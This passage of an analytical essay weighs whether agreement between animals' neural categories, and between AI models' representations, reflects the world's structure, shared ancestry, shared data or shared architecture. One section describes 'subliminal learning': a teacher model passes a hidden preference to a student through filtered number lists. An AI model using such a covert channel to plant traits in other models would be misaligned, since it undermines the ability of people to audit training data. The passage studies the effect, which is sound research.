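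In the basic task, an animal sees a picture with between one and five dots and, after a short delay, a second picture. It has to respond if the second has the same number of dots. The experimenters vary the size and arrangement of the dots so that the animal can't succeed by matching the picture's appearance. Nieder, Freedman and Miller (2002), in *Representation of the Quantity of Visual Items in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, recorded from monkeys during this task and found neurons that each fired most for a particular number. A neuron tuned to three, for example, fired less for two or four dots, and less again for one or five.

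Ditz and Nieder (2015), in *Neurons selective to the number of visual items in the corvid songbird endbrain*, found the same kind of tuning in crows. They recorded from the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a region at the back of the forebrain that handles complex tasks much as the prefrontal cortex does in monkeys. The neurons' firing was also related to whether the crow answered correctly, which suggests that the crow was using that activity.

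In both animals, a logarithmic scale also describes the neural data on number better than a linear scale does, so ratios matter more than differences. On the logarithmic scale, the distance between two and three is ln(3/2), or 0.41, and the distance between four and five is ln(5/4), or 0.22. Two and three should therefore be easier to tell apart, although each pair differs by one dot.

The experimenters may have created the agreement by training both species on the same task. *Neurons in the Endbrain of Numerically Naive Crows Spontaneously Encode Visual Numerosity* (Wagener, Loconsole and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings from crows that had never learned to judge number. Some NCL neurons still responded most strongly to a particular number of items. Nieder's group has reported the same in untrained monkeys.

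People also judge weight, loudness and brightness on a roughly logarithmic scale, so the scale could be a common feature of how nervous systems represent quantities. A shared logarithmic scale is still a more specific similarity than the ability of both crows and monkeys to tell two from three.

### What birds and mammals inherited

Both the monkey's prefrontal cortex and the crow's NCL develop from the pallium, the upper part of the embryonic forebrain. In mammals, most of the pallium becomes the neocortex, a sheet with six layers. In birds, its neurons form clusters instead. Biologists have long disagreed about whether the clusters and layers are versions of one ancestral circuit.

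*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, one of two relevant papers published in *Science* in 2025, compares how these circuits develop in amniotes, the group that contains mammals, birds and reptiles. According to Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), the brain areas responsible for complex cognition have different origins in mammals, birds and reptiles, and the similar circuits in them result from convergent evolution. The University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* also describes the neural circuits as having developed independently. It reports that Fernando García-Moreno, one of the researchers, thinks different genetic programs give rise to the neurons involved.

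The other paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compares the cells themselves. It draws on atlases of the adult and developing chicken brain, which record which genes are active in each cell and where the cells are, along with similar data from mice and reptiles. The results differ between two broad classes of neuron:

- **Inhibitory neurons** reduce the activity of other cells. Birds share most types with mammals and reptiles.
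- **Excitatory neurons** increase the activity of other cells. The types in and around the hippocampus, which is important for memory, are similar across the groups, but those in other parts of the pallium have diverged.

The question of whether birds and mammals evolved this circuit separately may not have a yes-or-no answer. A circuit consists of cell types, connections between them and a position in the brain, and an ancestor can supply some of these without the others. Birds and mammals could, for example, have inherited the same cell types but evolved the connections separately. Zaremba (2025), in *Development and Evolution of pallial cell types and structures in amniotes*, takes a similar view, describing conserved, divergent and convergent aspects of the pallium and questioning long-standing assumptions about which regions correspond.

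Whether the shared parts matter for number tuning depends on what they do, as it did with Pax-6 and eyes. Inhibition helps make neurons selective in many brain circuits. If the inherited inhibitory cells tend to produce sharply tuned neurons wherever they occur, some of the resemblance between the crow and the monkey comes from their common ancestor. If the tuning comes mostly from the connections between excitatory cells, the case for independence is stronger. Nobody has yet done the equivalent of removing the inherited part to see whether number tuning survives. The cell atlas also came from chickens, whose NCL may not be exactly like a crow's.

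A category can also be older than the circuit that now represents it. Some fish can tell small numbers of items apart, so the common ancestor of birds and mammals may have had some sense of number too. In each lineage, this ability could then have shifted to newly evolved parts of the brain. If so, comparing the forebrains of crows and monkeys would make it look as if they had evolved a sense of number independently, even though both had inherited it.

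Ord and Summers found that reports of different traits serving the same function were common among both close and distant relatives, unlike reports of similar body forms. If crows and monkeys counted using quite different neural codes, that would be an example. The actual crow results are more impressive because the two species' codes look alike.

Orientation maps are a smaller example of the same kind. Schmidt and Wolf mention that barn owls have periodic maps of preferred angle in the Wulst, a visual area of the forebrain, while pigeons have a mixed layout even though they see quite sharply. If owls and mammals inherited their maps from a common ancestor, other birds such as pigeons must have lost them, so separate evolution seems more likely.

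### Number-tuned units in untrained networks

Crows and monkeys may also have similar neurons because number preferences can emerge from visual object recognition, without a common ancestor or anything the animals have learned. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition*, trained an artificial network to name objects in photographs. When they then showed it pictures of dots, 9.6% of the units they examined had a preferred number, although the training had never required counting.

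Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, also found number-tuned units in a network with random connections that had not learned anything. The units' responses resembled those of neurons in the brain. This ruled out the possibility that number tuning came from the photographs, which contain countable things.

Kim and colleagues traced the tuning to a combination of two kinds of units. Some units in a random network respond more as the number of dots increases, and others respond less. A unit in a later layer that adds their responses can respond most to a number in between. The following made-up values show how.

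| Dots | Unit that increases | Unit that decreases | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The later unit prefers three, although neither of its inputs does. Different random connections weight the inputs differently and so produce different preferred numbers.

This weakens the argument from crows and monkeys. In the first section's calculation, finding a category in one system multiplied the odds that it reflects the world by 0.8/0.2, or 4. But if almost any layered visual network would contain number-tuned units, the probability of finding them is high whether or not the category reflects the world. If that probability is 0.8 in both cases, the factor is 1, and finding the units in a second species, however distantly related, multiplies the odds by 1 again.

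I would not take this as far as saying that number tuning tells us nothing about the world.

The random network still responds to a real difference between pictures, the number of dots. But the result undermines the idea that evolution must have singled out number because it matters. A network can also have tuned units without using them. Kim and colleagues had to train a simple classifier on the units' responses before the network could compare numbers, whereas the firing of crow neurons was related to the birds' own choices. That link to behaviour is better evidence that number is useful to a crow than the tuning is.

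The network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters across the whole picture and passed the results through a series of layers. Engineers based this design partly on research on the visual cortex of mammals, so the network was not entirely independent of animal brains. The finding therefore shows that number tuning can arise without learning or a common ancestor, but not that it would arise in every kind of network.

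### Octopuses, flies and vertebrates

The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had at most a very simple brain. Octopuses evolved their camera-type eyes and large brains separately from vertebrates, so categories shared by an octopus and a vertebrate would be unusually good evidence that species can arrive at the same categories independently.

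Pungor, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Functional organization of visual responses in the octopus optic lobe*, made the first direct recordings of visual responses in the central brain of a cephalopod, the group that includes octopuses and squid. They used two-photon calcium imaging, in which a dye glows more brightly when a cell is active. They recorded from the optic lobe, the main visual processing centre, while the octopus's eye viewed light and dark spots on a screen.

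Cells in the octopus's optic lobe responded to spots in particular places, and neighbouring cells responded to neighbouring places. The lobe therefore contains a map of the visual scene, like the visual areas of vertebrates. Cells in deeper layers were more selective for size. Some responses were to light spots and others to dark ones, as in vertebrates, but the octopus processed light and dark spots differently across space, in ways that Pungor and colleagues think may suit underwater scenes.

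None of this shows that octopuses have the same categories as vertebrates. A map of the scene records where things are but doesn't sort them into kinds, and the stimuli were spots on a screen, not objects such as crabs or predators. To find out whether an octopus groups crabs with shrimps and apart from stones, researchers would have to show it many objects and compare the similarity structures, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues did with primates. It also isn't clear that the optic lobe is the right place to look for categories.

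The map may also have a mundane explanation. A lens puts neighbouring parts of the scene next to each other on the retina, and short connections from the retina to the brain would tend to keep them together. This explanation still relies on facts about the world, but they are rather general facts about optics and the resources that long connections require.

The visual systems of flies and mammals resemble each other in more detail. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* describes a comparison that goes back to the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. In both animals, signals pass through three layers of cells before leaving the retina or its equivalent, and strong sideways connections modify them at both junctions between the layers. Their common ancestor could have had such a retina, but this is unlikely according to the review. The ancestor of chordates, the group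 that includes vertebrates, probably had little more than a patch of pigment cells connected directly to the brain.

This is a fairly specific match between distant relatives, and it suggests that there are only a few good ways to carry out the early stages of image processing. But it is still a match in how nervous systems handle light. Comparisons between species with an older common ancestor provide better evidence for independence, but the traits researchers have compared in those species are further from categories.

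### Colour, where close relatives disagree

A list of agreements between species can mislead if nobody looks for disagreements. Colour is a good place to look because wavelength varies continuously, but people divide colours into groups such as red, green and blue. Macaques have much the same cone cells as humans and similar visual circuits, but they have no language.

Garside, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *The origin of color categories*, tested whether macaques have colour categories like ours. A monkey saw a colour, then tried to pick its match from several options. If an animal groups a range of colours together, its wrong choices should lean towards the centre of that group. The researchers also used simulations to check whether an uneven scale of colour differences could produce the same errors.

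Garside and colleagues found shared colour categories in people but not in macaques. One monkey seemed to have a colour category of its own, so macaques can apparently form such categories even though they don't share them. The researchers conclude that the categories people share depend on language or some other cognitive ability that macaques lack.

This difference in colour categories between humans and macaques counts against the view that inherited eyes and circuits are enough to produce shared categories. It is also a problem for the simplest version of the view that the world produces them, since macaques see much the same colours in the same light. But it makes the two species' agreement about objects somewhat more informative, because if they can differ about colour, sharing an ancestor 25 to 30 million years ago did not guarantee agreement about everything else.

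Zebra finches are much more distant relatives, and they do divide a range of colours into categories. Caves, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Categorical perception of colour signals in a songbird*, tested females on colours from orange to red, the range found in males' bills. The birds learned that food was hidden only under two-coloured discs. They were better at distinguishing two colours from opposite sides of a particular boundary than two equally different colours from the same side, a pattern psychologists call categorical perception.

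Males' bills vary continuously from orange to red, so the boundary does not correspond to any gap in nature. It could still be useful, because bill colour can indicate a male's condition, and a female who has to accept or reject him might benefit from sorting bills into two groups.

Finches and humans both have colour categories, but this does not show that they arrived independently at the same ones. Caves and colleagues did not test whether the finches' boundary matches the one that English speakers draw between orange and red, and finches have four types of cone for colour vision where people have three. Bosch and colleagues note that even among humans, individuals from different cultures can perceive colours differently.

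### How the cases compare

The table below grades these cases for specificity, independence and scope, following Powell and Mariscal. The grades are judgements, and a single experiment could change some of them. Number comes closest to an abstract category that evolved separately. The untrained networks matter here because they suggest that crows and monkeys could agree about number for a reason that has little to do with how the world is divided, even if they evolved the category independently. Macaque colour categories have no grades because no match was found.

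| Case | Age of last common ancestor (million years) | Specificity | Independence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object categories in humans and macaques | 25–30 | high for broad groups, not found for individual faces | low | uncertain |
| Colour categories in humans and macaques | 25–30 | no match | – | – |
| Pinwheel density in ferrets, tree shrews, galagos and cats | more than 65 | high, but for layout only | disputed | moderate |
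| Number-tuned neurons in crows and monkeys | about 320 | fairly high | fairly high for circuits, uncertain for the ability | wide |
| Categorical perception of colour in zebra finches and humans | about 320 | low | probably high | uncertain |
| Visual maps in octopuses and vertebrates | more than 500 | low | high | wide |

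## Whether AI models agree because their training data overlap

AI researchers can test directly whether shared training data make models agree. They can train two networks on the same pictures, train two more on different pictures, and compare how closely each pair agrees.

"Shared data" can refer to three situations. Two models may learn from the same examples, such as the same photographs. They may learn from different examples from one source, such as two halves of a photograph collection. Or they may learn from different sources that describe the same world, such as photographs and laser scans of the same street. The table shows what could make two models agree in each situation.

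| Possible cause of agreement | Same examples | Different examples, one source | Different sources, same world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised examples | yes | no | no |
| How people chose the examples | yes | yes | only if they chose alike for both sources |
| The structure of the world | yes | yes | yes |
| The networks' design | yes | yes | yes |

### Varying the number of shared examples

Li and colleagues trained pairs of small models on datasets of equal size and varied the proportion of examples the two datasets shared from 0 to 1. They used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier; a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images); and small GPT-style language models. Both models in each pair had the same architecture.

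For the classifiers, they controlled the overlap within each class. At an overlap of 0.5, half of the cat pictures in one dataset also appeared in the other. For the language models, they cut a text into 80 blocks and distributed them between the two datasets. They trained ten pairs of image models and six pairs of language models for each dataset, then compared the models in each pair with CKA.

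Models generally agreed more when their training data overlapped more, both on new examples from the training source and on unfamiliar material such as pictures of house numbers. A few autoencoder results did not follow this pattern, which Li and colleagues attribute to that model's small capacity.

Models become more alike as they share more training examples, but the similarity score at zero overlap matters more than this trend for judging how much of their agreement depends on shared examples. If CKA rose from 0.2 to 0.9 as the overlap increased, most of the agreement would depend on shared examples, whereas very little would if it rose from 0.8 to 0.9. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on separate sets of faces were still significantly similar.

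In another experiment, the two models shared whole classes instead of individual pictures, so their tasks overlapped as well as their data. Agreement mostly rose with overlap again, but it fell for models trained on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet when Li and colleagues tested them on pictures from classes that both models had learned. They suggest that models with more classes in common spread their representations over a wider range, which makes the differences between them larger. That explanation is doubtful, because CKA stays the same if all of a model's values grow by the same factor. Agreement may have fallen instead because a greater overlap also meant more classes in the test.

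### The same pictures with different labels

To separate the effect of the task from that of the data, Li and colleagues made pictures that each combined one of 8 shapes, one of 10 digits and one of 10 colours. Both networks in a pair learned from the same pictures, and only the labels differed.

| Labels for one network | Labels for the other | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| shape | digit | 8 and 10 |
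| two attributes | two attributes, one of them in common | 80 and 80, or 80 and 100 |
| shape, digit and colour | shape, digit and colour | 800 and 800 |

CKA was higher when the labels had more in common. The pictures were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that similar tasks produce similar representations, as the Umwelt hypothesis predicts.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the labels became more detailed as they became more alike. A network distinguishing 800 combinations must keep track of shape, digit and colour, while one that learns only shapes can ignore the other two. Two networks that both learned only shapes would also have had identical tasks, but with just eight classes. If they agreed less than the networks with 800 classes, some of the increase would come from the detail in the labels.

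Li and colleagues also compared the effects using mutual information, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the CKA score. The average was 0.360 when they varied the data, 0.566 when they varied the task and 0.747 when they varied both. It is tempting to conclude that the task matters more than the data, but the figures are not strictly comparable:

- The figure for data averages over classifiers, autoencoders and language models. The figure for task comes only from ResNet-18 on the artificial pictures, where noise may have obscured the effect less.
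- Mutual information has an upper limit that depends on how many levels of overlap the experiment includes. For equally common levels, measured with natural logarithms, the limit is 1.10 for three levels and 1.79 for six.
- Mutual information measures how predictable the score is, not how much it changes. A small but reliable rise from 0.80 to 0.82 can produce a higher value than a large, erratic one.
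- It does not distinguish between rises and falls. The decline in agreement on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet therefore adds to the figure of 0.747 instead of reducing it.

Agreement that stays the same at every level of overlap also adds nothing to mutual information. The three figures are therefore compatible with shared data explaining most or very little of the agreement between models.

### Networks that learned from different faces

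In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when two networks share no training pictures. They studied diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Such a model contains a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean picture from a noisy one.

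A good denoiser has to learn which pictures are common. Suppose that a pixel is either black (0) or white (1), and that random noise with a standard deviation of 1 changes its value to 0.8. If black and white are equally common, the best estimate of the original value is 0.57. If white is three times as common as black, the best estimate is 0.80. In general, for a noisy picture y and noise with standard deviation σ,

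(f(y) − y) / σ² = ∇ log p(y)

where f(y) is the best estimate of the clean picture and p(y) is the probability density of the noisy one. The right-hand side gives the direction in which noisy pictures become more probable fastest. A network that denoised perfectly at every noise level would therefore have learned the whole distribution of pictures.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues took two sets of faces from CelebA, a large collection of photographs of celebrities, with no picture in both. They trained one denoiser on each set and had both generate a face from the same random noise. The results depended on the size of the sets:

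- With up to 100 pictures each, the networks produced near-copies of their own training pictures, so their faces differed.
- With 1,000 pictures, they produced distorted versions of training pictures.
- With 100,000 pictures, they produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble their training pictures.

Memorised examples cannot explain the agreement, because the networks agreed only after they stopped memorising. Kadkhodaie and colleagues report similar results for photographs of bedrooms and for a second type of network.

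Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, replicated the finding with more kinds of pictures, including churches. They also found that a convolutional network and a transformer trained on separate sets of 30,000 faces still turned the same noise into similar faces. These faces resembled each other more than they resembled the nearest training pictures.

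The agreement is weaker in fine detail. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 CelebA faces by giving both the same pictures at different noise levels. Their outputs diverged when there was little noise to remove, which is when a diffusion model settles the details. Wang and colleagues' theory also implies that networks need more examples to agree on details than on the overall picture.

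### What the two halves still have in common

Two polling companies that call different people from the same telephone directory should get similar results, but both will miss anyone who isn't listed. Training two models on separate halves of a photograph collection has the same weakness, because both halves lack whatever the collection leaves out.

Suppose 80% of the faces in a collection are smiling, because people smile for photographs, but only 40% of faces on the street are. Two random sets of 100,000 pictures from the collection will typically differ by about 0.2 percentage points in their share of smiling faces, but both shares will be about 40 points higher than the share on the street. Adding more pictures from the collection will make the two sets agree more closely without bringing either closer to 40%.

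Wang and colleagues show how much of the agreement such shared statistics can explain. They replaced the networks with a formula that uses only the average picture and the covariances, which record how each pair of pixel values varies together. For very strong starting noise, the formula is approximately

generated picture = μ + Σ^(1/2) z

where μ is the average picture, Σ is the table of covariances and z is the starting noise, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Nothing in the formula represents an eye or a nose. But the two halves of the collection had almost the same averages and covariances, so the formula produced nearly identical pictures for both, and these looked like the networks' faces.

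This is only part of the explanation. Faces that were closer to the formula's prediction were also more consistent between the two halves, but the correlation was just 0.24. The networks also disagreed with each other much more than the simplified theory predicts, so they must have learned more than averages and covariances.

Wang and colleagues also divided the pictures unevenly. They sorted the pictures along one of the main directions of variation, then formed two sets with different averages or different amounts of variation. Networks trained on these sets agreed much less than networks trained on random halves. Both sets still contained real photographs from the same collection, so changing the selection was enough to reduce the agreement. Agreement between networks trained on random halves is therefore evidence about the collection, and not necessarily about the world.

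### Preferences that the networks bring

The design of the networks also contributes to the agreement. Kadkhodaie and colleagues point out that the number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary distribution of pictures grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A hundred thousand faces can be enough only because the networks are biased towards some solutions from the start.

They looked for these preferences by training a network to remove noise from pictures of disks that varied only in position, size and the brightness of the disk and its background. When there is little noise, an ideal denoiser would preserve only those variations. The network also preserved wave-like patterns along the edge of the disk and across the background, so it removed less noise than it could have. Another network with the same design would presumably make the same mistake, even if it had learned from different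 disks. The two would then agree about a structure that the disks do not have.

*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the idea that convolutional networks favour such patterns, but finds that transformers apparently do not. Since Wang and colleagues got similar faces from both kinds of network, this preference cannot fully explain the agreement, and the statistics of the shared collection are a better candidate.

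Diffusion models may also agree more readily than other systems, because there is only one best denoiser for a given distribution of pictures and level of noise. Wang and colleagues contrast this with other image generators, such as generative adversarial networks, in which rotating the space of starting noise changes the face that each noise sample produces without making the model any worse. Two equally good models of that kind can therefore turn the same noise into different faces.

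The diffusion results are strong evidence that networks can learn the same function from different examples. They are only indirect evidence about CKA or nearest-neighbour scores, because networks with similar outputs can have different representations.

### Agreement before training

Networks may also have similar representations before training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between the trained models and 0.864 between versions of the same models with random weights.

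Usama and Chang conclude that much of the convergence between language models comes from the transformer architecture, and that training drives models apart. The second conclusion is doubtful, because elsewhere the same study gives trained models average agreement scores of 0.830 on easy problems, 0.897 on hard ones, and 0.944 in the middle layers. The averages may cover different layers, but if these are the right figures to compare with the 0.864 for untrained models, training left agreement much the same or increased it.

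The high CKA score for untrained models is more reliable, because their nearest-neighbour score was also high. The models agreed on 59% of each problem's five nearest neighbours, while chance would give less than 1%. A few unusual problems, like the jellyfish in the first section, could raise CKA but could not produce that much agreement on neighbours.

One possible reason untrained models agree is that a random network preserves some of the similarity in its input. Two problems with nearly the same wording will produce similar activity in almost any network. In that case, the models would agree because the experimenter gave them the same texts, and their agreement would not involve training data or any knowledge of the world beyond the wording of the problems.

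By Shang and colleagues' measure of direction, untrained transformers hardly agreed at all, so whether architecture looks like an important cause depends on the measure. Trained and untrained models might also get similar scores for different reasons, since training might replace agreement about wording with agreement about meaning. A high score before training means that an equally high score after training needs no special explanation, but it does not show that the architecture produced both.

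Both models in each pair that Li and colleagues tested had the same architecture, so even if two models trained on no common examples agreed closely, the architecture might be responsible. Architecture is less likely to explain the diffusion results, because an untrained denoiser cannot produce a face and two quite different architectures produced similar faces.

Usama and Chang also found that their models had more similar representations on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved. The difference was clear for science and misconceptions but very small for common sense. Mathematics showed the opposite pattern, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. If models agreed mainly because they had grasped the same facts, one would expect more similar representations on easy problems in every category.

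### Traits that pass from one model to another

Models can also acquire a shared trait from training data that contain no visible sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) investigates one such effect, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called "subliminal learning". Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

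Two models with no documents in common may therefore still not be independent. Searching the student's training data for the word "cat" would find nothing, because the connection lies in which model produced the numbers.

However, Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile and depended on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training method that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, ordinary training adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 learns two narrow tables, with 16,000 numbers in total, whose product is the correction.

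The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. In one experiment with Qwen, the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student mentioned them in 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues adjusted all the weights. It also mostly disappeared, falling to 12.9% at rank 32, when they removed the system prompt that had accompanied the numbers during training ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud").

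In these experiments, the teacher and the student also started as the same model, so the results do not show that a preference can pass between unrelated models in this way. The results also make it unlikely that hidden signals explain the broad agreement between models from different companies. When companies first train a large model, they adjust all of its weights, which is closer to the condition in which the effect disappeared. Openly copying another model's answers is a more plausible way for models to become alike.

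### Shared mistakes

Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence of a shared origin, because independent models would also agree if they had learned the truth. Agreement on wrong answers is stronger evidence. For example, if two pupils both write that Lyon is the capital of France, one may have copied from the other.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two language models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

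| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected if models guess among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture, but also if they were more accurate. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of the questions that both get wrong. The estimate rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points.

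This seems to count against the world-driven explanation. Huh and colleagues expect stronger models to agree more because they represent reality better, but here stronger models also agree more about things that are false.

Random guessing is too low a standard of comparison, though. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting. If three-quarters of all mistakes on each Helm question fell on one tempting answer and the rest were evenly divided, independent models would agree 59% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models may agree more because the questions they still get wrong have especially tempting answers. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models agree more, because they would choose the same correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

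Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés suited particular jobs. They treated a human rating as the truth and subtracted it from each model's rating. The remaining errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. But if the human rating was wrong, subtracting it added the same error to every model's result. If the model and human errors were all independent and of the same typical size, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.5.

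Some pairs of models agree too often for any of this to explain. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions (roughly 3,100), and they gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A common origin is by far the most likely explanation, but anyone relying on published information would have counted the models as independent.

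Comparing models with people would help show how much agreement the questions themselves produce. Kim and colleagues cite such a comparison for creative tasks, in which Wenger and Kenett found that language models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do. People live in the same world and have far more direct contact with it, so sharing a world does not by itself make responses as uniform as the models' are. However, companies also train their models to be helpful in similar ways, which could account for some of the uniformity.

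The errors give a rough idea of how few independent cases a leaderboard might contain. On Helm, agreement exceeds the level expected from random guessing by 27 percentage points out of a possible 67, a proportion of 0.4. Using 0.4 as the correlation r in the first section's formula, 71 models would be equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones. The true number is probably higher, because tempting wrong answers account for some of the 0.4, and agreement about answers may differ from agreement between representations. But even if r were 0.1, the 71 models would be equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

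## Whether agreement between image and text models is independent evidence

Two language models may agree because they were trained on the same web pages. That cannot explain agreement between a language model and a model trained only on photographs, because one learns from words and the other from pixel values. If both represent ships as similar to each other and different from birds, the obvious thing they have in common is the world that the words and pictures are about. So agreement between image and text models looks like the best evidence that AI models converge because of the world's structure.

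The agreement between image and text models doesn't depend on captions. Shang and colleagues measured directional agreement of 0.306 between the language model Llama and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. They measured 0.311 between Llama and CLIP, but that result is weaker evidence because CLIP learned from captions.

### What people contribute to both media

People decide what to photograph and what to write about, and they often choose the same things. At weddings, for example, they photograph cakes, rings and white dresses, and they write about them too. An image model and a text model could both learn that cakes go with white dresses without sharing any training files, but their agreement would mainly reflect what people do and record at weddings.

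The measured agreement between a vision model and a language model also depends partly on what caption writers choose to mention. Researchers give the vision model a picture and the language model a caption, usually written by someone looking at that picture. Suppose a photograph shows a fishing boat in fog at dusk. The language model will place the caption "a fishing boat in the harbour" near other descriptions of boats and harbours, but it will place "a grey evening with poor visibility" near other descriptions of weather. The vision model will place the photograph near the same images either way, so changing the caption can change the agreement score.

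But people's choices can't explain everything, because photographing forty ships does not make them look alike. DINO had no names to learn from, so if it groups ships together, ships must share visible features that such a network can detect. Its agreement with a language model is therefore evidence that things with the same name tend to look alike in photographs. This is a fact about ships as well as photographers, but a modest one, since people name things partly by how they look.

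### How closely image and text models agree

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared image–text agreement with agreement between models of the same kind. They used the mutual nearest-neighbour score with ten neighbours and 1,024 captioned pictures, which gives a chance level of about 0.01.

| Models compared | Captioned pictures | Score |
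|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (images) and Qwen3-8B (text) | Wikipedia | 0.143 |
| Best image and text models | COCO and DOCCI, with captions that people wrote to describe the pictures | above 0.3 |
| Two image models | Wikipedia | up to 0.538 |
| Two text models | Wikipedia | about 0.5 |

Captions strongly affect the measured agreement between image and text models. Wikipedia's captions are short and often describe little of what is visible, whereas DOCCI's are long and detailed. When Herbst and colleagues kept the DOCCI pictures and the image and text models the same but used a language model to shorten the captions, agreement fell. A low score on Wikipedia may therefore reflect the captions more than how the models represent the world.

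On COCO and DOCCI, the best separately trained image and text models even agreed more than the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained together to match pictures with captions. But the agreement is confined to a small part of each representation. On the Wikipedia pictures, about 100 dimensions captured most of it, while the language models' full representations had between 1,536 and 5,120.

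Agreement between image and text models also depends on which pictures are used. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, rotated the representations of four vision models into a common space and measured how far apart the four representations of each picture were. Agreement with language models was up to twice as high on subsets of pictures that the vision models represented similarly as on other subsets.

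Hosseini and colleagues have not yet identified what the high-agreement pictures have in common. These pictures might be clear views of single objects with familiar names. If so, image and text models would agree most where photographers and caption writers follow the same conventions.

### Larger collections

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that 1,024 pictures are too few to test whether two models represent things in the same way. With so few pictures, two models may have the same nearest neighbour for an item only because the collection contains nothing closer.

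Suppose that 1% of all pictures show ships, and that two models agree about which pictures those are but about nothing else. A collection of 1,000 pictures contains about ten ships, so a ship's ten nearest neighbours are nearly the same in both models, and the overlap score is close to 1. A collection of a million contains about 10,000 ships. The ten nearest neighbours now differ between the models, and the two lists overlap by only about 10/10,000, or 0.001. Comparing the nearest 10,000 pictures instead of the nearest ten returns the score to nearly 1.

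Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama. As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. The score stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead.

The decline was slower than in the ship example. The collection grew almost 15,000-fold while the ten-neighbour score fell by a factor of about 17, to 0.008, which is still thousands of times the chance level. The models may therefore agree about more than broad categories, but Koepke and colleagues report that most of the matches in their examples from the large collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

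Even with large collections, pairs of models of the same kind scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Two vision models can therefore agree about which ships are most alike, but a vision model and a language model mostly cannot.

### Whether the captions or the models are responsible

A language model can't group cars by the direction they face if the captions never mention it. To see whether more detailed captions would increase agreement between image and text models, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures. Agreement rose with caption length at first but stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

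Koepke and colleagues then compared image–text agreement with the agreement between two vision models. Image–text agreement reached 83–92% of the vision models' level when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the largest differences between pictures. It reached only 51–58% under representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the full ranking of distances between pictures. They conclude that image and text models share a coarse layout but organise the details differently.

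One of their results does not fit this conclusion well. When they ranked distances only between pictures of the same ImageNet class, image–text agreement reached 77–85% of the level of agreement between vision models. By that standard, image and text models agreed more about the differences between pictures of one class, such as goldfish, than about the arrangement of the whole collection.

The results with long captions also leave open whether information is missing. Language models agreed closely with one another about the fine differences, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98, which Koepke and colleagues take as a sign that the text encodes fine structure. But all the language models were given the same captions. If Gemini left out a detail that affects the vision models' representations, every language model lacked it, and they could still agree perfectly.

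Even so, the evidence for agreement is much better for broad categories than for details, and human description most easily explains agreement on broad categories. Almost any caption for a picture of a ship will contain "ship" or a similar word. If there is an even chance that shared human description would produce the agreement whatever the world is like, then by the calculation used earlier for inherited development, the agreement can at most double the odds that the category reflects the world.

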